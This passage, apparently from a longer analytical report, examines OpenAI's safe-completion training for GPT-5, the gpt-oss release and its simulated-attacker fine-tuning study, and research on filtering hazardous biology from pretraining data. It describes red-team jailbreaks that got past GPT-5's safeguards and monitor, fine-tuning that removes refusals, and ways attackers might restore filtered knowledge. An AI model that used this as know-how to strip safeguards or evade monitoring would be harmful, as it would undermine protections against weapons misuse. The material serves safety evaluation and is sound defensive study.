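Multiplying the scores means that the full procedure earns no reward, however useful the student would find it, and it rewards the model for doing better than a bare refusal. The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Because safety is scored by degree, an answer that breaks the policy slightly can earn more than one that follows it completely. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy, but the formula alone does not guarantee this, and the result depends largely on how severely the safety grader marks borderline answers.

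### The experiments

Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods in a controlled experiment with two models resembling o4-mini. The models had the same architecture, pretraining data and other post-training, and differed only in the style of safety training. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This comparison is closer to real use but is weaker evidence about the method, because the two models differ in many other respects.

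OpenAI tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade the answers. In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model was safer than the other model on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

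Helpfulness also improved. In the controlled experiment, it rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a 1-to-4 scale. Some of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice or useful alternatives a higher one.

Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts, drawn at random from the same pool, without seeing OpenAI's policy. Their results were similar:

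| Comparison | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled model with refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model with safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained model in one area, malicious prompts about illicit activity, a category that includes biological weapons and cybercrime. Yuan and colleagues thought the additional failures were probably less severe. A reward that allows minor violations in exchange for more help could produce this pattern, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

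OpenAI ran a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some that only appeared dangerous. The controlled safe-completion model was no safer than the one with refusal training, but it was more helpful by roughly half a point on the four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking, by contrast, was substantially safer than o3, and its failures were milder. Of its unsafe answers, 14.7 percent carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

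Changing the training method alone therefore made answers about biology more useful without making them safer. Much of GPT-5's improvement over o3 probably came from something else, and the biological taxonomy and the rules based on it are good candidates. The method may also work better in stronger models, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. But the smaller version of GPT-5 Thinking scored 93.6 and 96.8 percent on OpenAI's two biological safety tests, slightly better than the full version on both, so model strength cannot be the whole explanation.

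### A response to the High designation?

GPT-5's designation as High is unlikely to have caused OpenAI to adopt safe-completion training. The company had described the intended behaviour for biology in June, seven weeks before the release, and it needed time before August to develop the method, run the controlled experiments and train GPT-5. But by June at the latest OpenAI expected a model to reach High soon, and that expectation could have influenced the work.

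Yuan and colleagues did not mention the designation. They wrote that refusal training was brittle when users hid their intentions and that it forced a choice between refusing too much and revealing too much. They also wrote that yes-or-no rules had suited early models such as GPT-4 but wasted newer reasoning models' ability to handle nuance. They cited research on over-refusal but did not mention user complaints. However, OpenAI had been recording over-refusal in its own tests for some time, and in April o3 still failed to help with 16 percent of the harmless requests.

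The breadth of the method also suggests that biology was not the main cause. OpenAI used safe-completion training in every GPT-5 model, including those it did not treat as High. The method covered sexual content, hate speech and private information as well as wrongdoing, and it applied to cybersecurity, where GPT-5 fell short of the High threshold. Anthropic had also made a similar change. Yuan and colleagues note that in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company reported preferring answers that both complied with policy and were more helpful.

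OpenAI would therefore probably have introduced safe-completion training even without the High designation. Biological risk was still part of the motive, since the researchers chose it as their case study and called dual-use biology a particularly difficult problem. The two motives are also related, because a detailed answer can do more harm as a model approaches High, and refusing more questions to prevent that harm will turn away more biologists.

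The biological rules are more closely connected to the designation. They covered the same domain as the tests, and OpenAI listed the training on its taxonomy among the safeguards it adopted because it was treating GPT-5 as High. However, the designation rested on a precautionary judgment, and OpenAI had planned for it before GPT-5's final tests.

### How well the training held

Outside testers found GPT-5's safety training better than o3's but far from sufficient on its own. Testers who had doctorates or were working towards them tried to get help with biological weapons from both models, and judged GPT-5 Thinking safer in 60 percent of comparisons, plus or minus about seven points. When testers tried to get the most complete answers they could, the two models gave relatively similar results, though o3 often disclosed slightly more.

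Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours trying to jailbreak GPT-5 Thinking through OpenAI's API. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which produced specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon. The company said that its separate monitor would have blocked all three. The UK AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's trained refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the resulting content, but one jailbreak evaded every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still fixing it when it published the model's system card.

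These results may not hold for GPT-5's successors. A model that knows more biology can reveal more when its safety training fails, and its general answers may be more useful to an attacker. Safe-completion training, like refusal training, leaves the knowledge in the model. This matters most for models that users can retrain, such as gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in the same month as GPT-5.

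The idea has since spread. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method changes what a model says when it refuses, but not which requests it refuses. Researchers can therefore make refusals more useful while keeping the yes-or-no decision that OpenAI had tried to move away from.

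## gpt-oss, August 2025

### Why an open release depends on training

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, while the smaller one needs 16 GB. Users can run both models without OpenAI's involvement.

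Releasing the weights of gpt-oss removed most of the protections that OpenAI used for its other models. With GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI could block dangerous answers with a separate monitor, ban users or fix a weakness, but nobody has to run a monitor alongside gpt-oss. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or to cause harm directly, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. A business that builds a product on gpt-oss can add its own filters, but an attacker would leave them out.

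In July OpenAI had postponed the release indefinitely to run more safety tests. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. At the launch OpenAI announced a red-teaming contest with a $500,000 prize fund, but anything contestants found could improve only later models, not copies people had already downloaded.

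Refusal training also gives less protection in an open-weight model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse with deliberative alignment, the method it had used for o1 and o3, and got results similar to those of its closed models. On a difficult test of requests about violent wrongdoing, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 81.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent for o4-mini. But Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all at OpenAI, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that further reinforcement learning could reduce refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero without lowering the model's scores on general benchmarks. They noted that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many other open models.

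Once an attacker has removed the refusals, the main remaining obstacle is what the model does not know or cannot do. A developer who wants lasting protection therefore has to look at what the model learns, and above all at the pretraining data.

### Two changes to the biology data

OpenAI reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the company also "downsampled" several biology-related datasets, so the model was trained on about half as much of that data.

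Downsampling, unlike filtering, thins out a whole dataset, including its harmless parts. If a developer keeps a random half of ten million biology papers, a fact that appears in hundreds of them will almost certainly remain, but a procedure described in only one has an even chance of being lost. The developer could instead keep every paper and show each one to the model half as often, so that nothing is lost entirely. OpenAI did not say which method it used.

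OpenAI also did not say which datasets it had downsampled, how many documents the filter had removed, how much hazardous material it had missed or how much ordinary science it had discarded. These omissions matter because even a filter with a low error rate could leave many hazardous documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) that focused on science, mathematics and coding. In the pretraining section of the model card, OpenAI mentioned the filter but not the downsampling, and it described no comparable removal of material on cyberattacks.

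To measure the effect of these choices, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar scores on general science and mathematics tests but whose biology data OpenAI had not downsampled. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology. After giving it the same training against refusals as gpt-oss, they found that gpt-oss did about as well, and concluded that the downsampling had no substantial effect. The best test would have been to train a second model on the full corpus with everything else the same, but OpenAI did not report doing so.

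The comparison is weak evidence because the two models may differ in many other ways. It is also little help in judging the CBRN filter, since OpenAI did not disclose whether o4-mini's data had gone through the same filter. Still, a large benefit from halving the biology data would probably have shown up in the scores, so the downsampling looks like a poor safeguard.

Wallace and colleagues also suggested that, since having less biology data had made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more of it. They did not test this, and elsewhere in the paper they conceded that restoring the documents removed by the CBRN filter might make the model more capable than their own fine-tuning had. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an independent study published the same month, provides better experimental evidence that filtering can resist retraining.

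### A simulated attacker

OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become by retraining it as an attacker might, a method it called malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually estimated the risk by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That measurement is of little use if an attacker can remove the refusals.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, access to relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They made two versions of gpt-oss-120b from a nearly finished checkpoint, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. They removed the biology version's refusals and trained it on relevant tasks with a web browser, and they trained the cybersecurity version on hacking challenges. OpenAI did not release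 either version. It also left AI self-improvement, the third category in its Preparedness Framework, out of the study because gpt-oss was not close to High in that category and fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that.

The researchers compared the results with those of o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had placed o3 below High in April, so a model weaker than o3 would presumably also be below High. The comparison with the open-weight models helped to show whether gpt-oss would give attackers much that they could not already download.

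### What the biology tests found

OpenAI's main biology tests covered written knowledge and the ability to diagnose failed experiments. The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with human experts.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
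| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on little-known practical details | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a higher benchmark | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below the experts |

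Wallace and colleagues reported that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, OpenAI used the released version of gpt-oss instead of the earlier checkpoint, and o3 came first on Tacit Knowledge too. The difference is too small to affect the overall result.

The change on Gryphon Free Response was much larger. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. The CBRN filter had not prevented the model from answering these questions well, although the fine-tuned version had a web browser and may have looked up some of what the filter had removed. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser.

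SecureBio ran four further tests, on which the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In a broader assessment that included laboratory design exercises and manual red teaming, SecureBio found that the model was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

After fine-tuning, gpt-oss was usually slightly more capable than the other open models. It was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response, its differences from all three rivals were within the margin of error. It clearly outperformed them on TroubleshootingBench. The researchers had not fine-tuned the rivals, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers already had.

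The timing of other companies' releases helped OpenAI. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing. OpenAI cited both when it concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Every developer can make the same argument about the previous developer's release, and Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small advances could eventually bring open models to High capability. They recommended considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

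### What the cyber tests found

Fine-tuning made less difference in cybersecurity. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges excluded from the training set, the improvement was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3.

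The evaluation also included five cyber ranges, longer exercises that simulate an attack on a network. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

Because gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, there were no refusals to remove. The web browser contributed useful information in only 4 percent of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as mishandling time limits and tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues thought more cyber practice had little effect because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general tasks of this kind.

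Repeated attempts would help an attacker, but only slowly. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the target software, but would find it harder to do so on a live system without being noticed.

### How firm the conclusion was

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning. The model came closer to that threshold in biology. The cybersecurity conclusion looks well supported for the attacks OpenAI tested, because the model could not complete any cyber range exercise unaided.

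In biology, OpenAI relied heavily on the comparison with o3. Yet two days after releasing gpt-oss, it treated GPT-5 Thinking as High, mainly to prepare for more capable updates, even though the model was only about as capable as o3 in biology. OpenAI would not be updating downloaded copies of gpt-oss, but users could, and OpenAI could not add safeguards when they did. If the company had been as cautious about gpt-oss as it was about GPT-5, it could reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

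There were also technical reasons for doubt. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was fairly small and incomplete, more elaborate tools might have improved the results, and some scores were noisy. Most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. However, the team had used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match, and had assembled some data that a novice would struggle to produce.

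### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside parties, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI said it acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI recorded nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, but METR counted eight in its own table, probably because the two organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had fully dealt with a recommendation on risk criteria.

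METR classed six of its recommendations as highly urgent:

- Check more thoroughly that the ProtocolQA results were reliable.
- Fine-tune the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA.
- Show how scores changed when the model used more computing power during a test.
- Explain what skills, data and computing power the attacker would have.
- Report refusals before and after fine-tuning, and separate them from failures of ability.
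- Publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High.

METR judged that OpenAI implemented the first five and partly addressed the last. The changes improved the study. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and retested all the models. It also trained gpt-oss to find errors in protocols, the kind of task on which the model was furthest behind human experts.

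METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline. If o3 was below High mainly because it could not debug protocols well enough, a modest improvement in that skill might take another model over the threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also answered written questions well but was weaker at troubleshooting.

OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", set in advance, for what would count as High in biology and chemistry, but it would not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. The published baselines were not entirely clear either. Wallace and colleagues described the 54 percent benchmark on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI called it the experts' consensus score in the model card. Without the thresholds, outsiders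 can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests but not how far either model was from High.

METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, though it said this did not affect its conclusions. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, or consider attackers or well-meaning companies with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gave the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrained the model for its own purposes and then published the result for others to build on.

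OpenAI asked only for recommendations on drawing out dangerous capabilities and adding tests, and it had to be able to carry them out within 14 working days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also covered mitigations (measures to reduce the danger). METR suggested one mitigation, which it marked as low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it. The review was therefore set up much more to improve the testing than to change the model.

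### Whether the study changed the model

The CBRN filter was older than gpt-oss, so the malicious fine-tuning study cannot have prompted it. OpenAI had already applied the filter to GPT-4o, a closed model, so the company would very probably have reused it for gpt-oss even without plans for such a study.

The downsampling is more likely to have been a response to an earlier finding. It was specific to biology, and OpenAI had not done it for o4-mini. It could also have hurt gpt-oss's performance in science, where OpenAI wanted it to do well, and on health questions, where OpenAI promoted its performance. OpenAI may well have known when it trained the model that o1-preview had reached medium risk for biological threats. But gpt-oss's knowledge cutoff is June 2024, three months before OpenAI published that rating, and the company has not said when it assembled the corpus or why it reduced the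 biology data. It is at least as likely that OpenAI reduced the data as a precaution because it planned an open release.

The study came too late to influence the original corpus because it used a nearly finished checkpoint. OpenAI had tried the method on o4-mini first. METR saw those preliminary results and gave advice, which OpenAI took into account in its later experiments on gpt-oss. In principle, the o4-mini results could have led OpenAI to change the later stages of gpt-oss's training, but neither OpenAI nor Wallace and colleagues reported such a change. They described several changes to the fine-tuning and the tests, but said of the released model only that its capabilities were similar to those of the checkpoint in the study.

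Wallace and colleagues wrote that the study's results "contributed to our decision to release the model", and OpenAI made a similar statement at the launch. These statements imply that worse results would have counted against release, but they do not show that OpenAI would have withheld or retrained the model.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a finding of High capability would have changed OpenAI's plans for gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed the launch without setting a new date, and The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark as writing, "This one can't be deprecated." The Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from highly capable models, and the monitors and account bans that OpenAI uses for closed models would not work for an open-weight one. Wallace and colleagues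 expected that small open models might reach High capability if progress continued, and wrote that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks. OpenAI had no such method ready for gpt-oss.

Retraining would have been practical. OpenAI reported that the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Spread over 10,000 chips, that is about nine days, though OpenAI would then have had to repeat the later training and the tests. The comparison with o4-mini gave little reason to think that halving the biology data again would help, so a stricter filter would have made more sense. OpenAI could also have withheld the larger model and released only gpt-oss-20b. It has not said whether it considered any of these options.

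Comparing gpt-oss with a later open-weight model might show whether the study changed OpenAI's approach to training data. The products on OpenAI's list of releases from late September to early November 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Images 2.6, cannot be used for this comparison because OpenAI announced them for use through its own services and did not describe them as open-weight.

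## Experiments on removing knowledge during pretraining, August 2025 to 2026

OpenAI did not report comparing gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Training such pairs is expensive even at a modest size, but from August 2025 several research groups did so and published the results, mostly for models far smaller than commercial ones. Their work is the best public evidence of what a developer could gain and lose by changing its pretraining data in response to a worrying test result.

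### Building and testing a filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic tried to remove information about CBRN weapons from pretraining data. The paper gives Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, as a reason for the work and does not cite a particular test result. Whether Anthropic also filtered the data for the Claude models it released is disputed.

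The filter scores every document for harmfulness and discards those above a threshold, so most of the work goes into the classifier that assigns the scores. Chen and colleagues tried six methods, some variants of one another.

| Kind of classifier | How it judges a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks the text against written rules about CBRN content | Very high |
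| Fine-tuned | A small language model scores the text after training on labelled examples | Moderate |
| Holdout loss | Two versions of a model predict the text, and a much better prediction by the version specialised in CBRN material counts as a sign of harm | Very high |
| FastText | A simple statistical model weighs short word sequences | Low |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely the text mentions names on a CBRN list | Lowest |

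The researchers had no documents already known to be harmful or harmless, so they generated both kinds to compare the classifiers. For the harmless set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. For the harmful set, a helpful-only version of the same model answered questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

They then calculated an F1 score for all the classifiers except the list of names. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags:

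F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The prompted classifier came first with 0.96, and the fine-tuned one scored 0.94.

A high F1 score on a small test set can be misleading because harmful documents are rare in a real corpus. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless documents, and a classifier catches 940 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 60 of the others. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.94. With the same error rates on a corpus of a million documents, of which 1,000 are harmful, it would catch 940 harmful documents and discard nearly 60,000 harmless ones. Raising the threshold would keep more of the harmless documents but also let through more of the harmful ones.

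Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier. They tested it alone, together with the list of names, and in a two-step filter with the prompted classifier. For each comparison, they pretrained two models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

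The two-step filter failed, even though it included the classifier with the best F1 score. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on WMDP than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggested that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. For example, an exam answer stays on one subject, whereas a web page may mention a dangerous method in a single paragraph. They also thought that harm might be too subtle to define in a prompt, but that a model might learn it from labelled examples. Adding the list of names did not consistently help, so they chose the fine-tuned classifier alone.

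### The size of the effect

Chen and colleagues reported that filtering cut performance on harmful questions by 33 percent "relative". At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent, each figure plus or minus 0.4 points. Chance on WMDP is 25 percent, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above it and the filtered one 5.8:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

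The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but this was only 2.9 percentage points because the unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing. The experiment does not show how the same filter would affect a stronger model. A model that scored 80 percent might lose far more than 2.9 points, or it might lose less than a third of its advantage because it could infer the missing facts from the remaining data.

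Filtering caused no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge, though the mathematics results were noisy. The comparison is otherwise well designed because the paired models isolate the effect of the data. But the researchers tried a range of thresholds before choosing the one they highlighted, which may make the result look better than it is. They described the model only as medium-sized and did not say what share of the corpus the filter removed.

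They also did not establish how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model or putting the information in the prompt, though another group had just tested both methods.

### Retraining a filtered model

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford filtered biology data for training open-weight models. Their two-stage filter could process a large corpus with little compute.

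The first stage checks each document against a list of key terms, which Llama 3.3 70B, an existing language model, extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms pass immediately, as about 92 percent of the pretraining documents did. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 documents checks the rest. It can distinguish instructions for creating a pathogen from advice on covering a cough to avoid spreading one. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train a model.

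The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a final phase with more high-quality and specialised text. Their "strong" filter discarded every document that the keyword list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase and 9.36 percent in the final one. The "weak" filter was the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96 percent. The researchers repeated a small part of the filtered data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

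*Deep Ignorance* also identified a flaw in WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent on its biology questions, well above the accuracy of either of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own selection of WMDP questions. A change of a few points in WMDP scores may therefore partly reflect test-taking skill. The *Deep Ignorance* team dropped questions that other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. It also made a 1,076-question version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on this version. The team saw no loss of general ability outside biology.

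The researchers then attacked the models by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on hazardous biology, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. The best alternative tested was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it handles a forbidden subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by such methods. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the missing biology in the filtered models.

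The researchers acknowledged that 300 million tokens is not very much. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands. They thought an attacker would have more trouble collecting good training material, since even the relatively harmless WMDP material had been expensive to produce. It is unknown how good that material would have to be.

To go beyond removing knowledge, the team also tried teaching models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspected that even false text about biology had made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

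Filtering appears to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from pretraining could make a model easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. *Deep Ignorance* speculated that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents that a developer can remove. If that is right, filtering could supplement refusal training on weapons but could not replace it.

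### When the information comes with the question

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this using the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, with one question about each written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question and the possible answers. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models performed well on the open-book version, much as the unfiltered model did.

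This matters because many products let models search the web. *Deep Ignorance* responds that if the information is that easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model would add little. That is a fair point about looking up a fact, but it is less reassuring when a novice can download a technical paper and needs help understanding it or combining it with others.

The researchers asked for test questions that non-experts would find trivial once they had the abstract. The results therefore show that a filtered model can pick out an answer from a passage, but not that it could guide someone through a laboratory project in a field it was not trained on.

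Circuit breaking has the opposite strengths to data filtering. It failed under retraining, but it stopped models from answering even when the prompt contained the answer. Applying it to a filtered model improved resistance to several kinds of attack. No combination of defenses stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information.

The same property could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. The researchers suggested that such a company could train the model without hazardous knowledge and connect it to a specialised database only for trusted users.

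### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents can remove text unrelated to the targeted knowledge. For example, an article about hydroponic farming may mention *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence and contain nothing else of medical interest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that acts on individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

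One version, called loss masking, lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. The other, called removal, also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Loss masking leaves the text readable, but the model may still learn something from the medical tokens.

Labelling single tokens is difficult because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford first used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found about 600 features related to medicine and labelled tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with certain neighbouring tokens. They then trained a classifier that needs much less compute, based on a model with 224 million parameters, to imitate these labels. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text.

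The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted medical articles. At the largest size, a model trained with tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

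The ratio is so large partly because models improve slowly as computing power grows. If, hypothetically, every tenfold increase in computing power reduced a model's prediction error by 10 percent, a 7,000-fold increase would reduce the error by only about a third. An attacker would not necessarily need 7,000 times as much computing power to restore the knowledge, because the attacker can start from a trained model that already understands English and biology.

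Ordinary tests nonetheless showed a clear loss of medical ability. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. When asked about common health problems, they gave fluent but nonsensical answers, including a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

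The researchers' explanation is that a model can easily separate material that was in its training data from material that was not. A model trained without a field is poor at distinguishing subjects within it, such as neurology and infectious disease. A developer might therefore struggle to combine filtering with rules like OpenAI's for GPT-5, which allow some kinds of help with biology and forbid others.

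When Rathi and Radford added errors to the labels used for token filtering, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but then the model gets worse at everything else unless the developer also makes it larger.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach lets the model learn the hazardous material but keeps it in a part of the network that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version of this through Anthropic's fellowship programme in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They mainly wanted to handle mislabelled documents, because when a filter misses a harmful document, its content becomes part of the model's general knowledge.

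They reserved a small share of the model's weights for the unwanted subject. Training then depends on the label of each document:

- On text labelled as hazardous, only the reserved weights learn.
- On text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to do without them.
- On unlabelled text, the whole model learns as usual.

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method still works when some labels are missing because the reserved weights soon specialise in the labelled subject, so most of the learning from later unlabelled documents on that subject also takes place in them.

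Shilov and colleagues tested removing Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount.

In a more realistic test, the researchers removed biology knowledge from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model lost more biology knowledge than filtered models did at any given level of general knowledge. Reaching the same general ability took about 5 or 6 percent more computing power. The models were too small for the WMDP benchmark, so the researchers could measure only how well the models predicted text. They expected the method, like filtering, to be weak when a user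 supplies the missing information.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. AE Studio, a technology company, carried out the work in collaboration with Anthropic. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. With filtering, a developer who wanted to offer advanced virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory but withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models.

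The new method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the network for every hazardous subject. If *E*₁ is the general part of the layer and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the modules, the output of a layer for an input *h* is

*m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*)

Each *m* is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off, and *m*₁ is always 1. When the model trains on virology, the general part and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from the result, but the general part learns only with a set probability, which was one half in the main experiment on real data. A lower probability would isolate the knowledge better but teach the model less virology.

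Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised body of code. Each subject had its own module that could be switched on or off, so one training run yielded 16 configurations. Switching off a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, with little effect on general ability.

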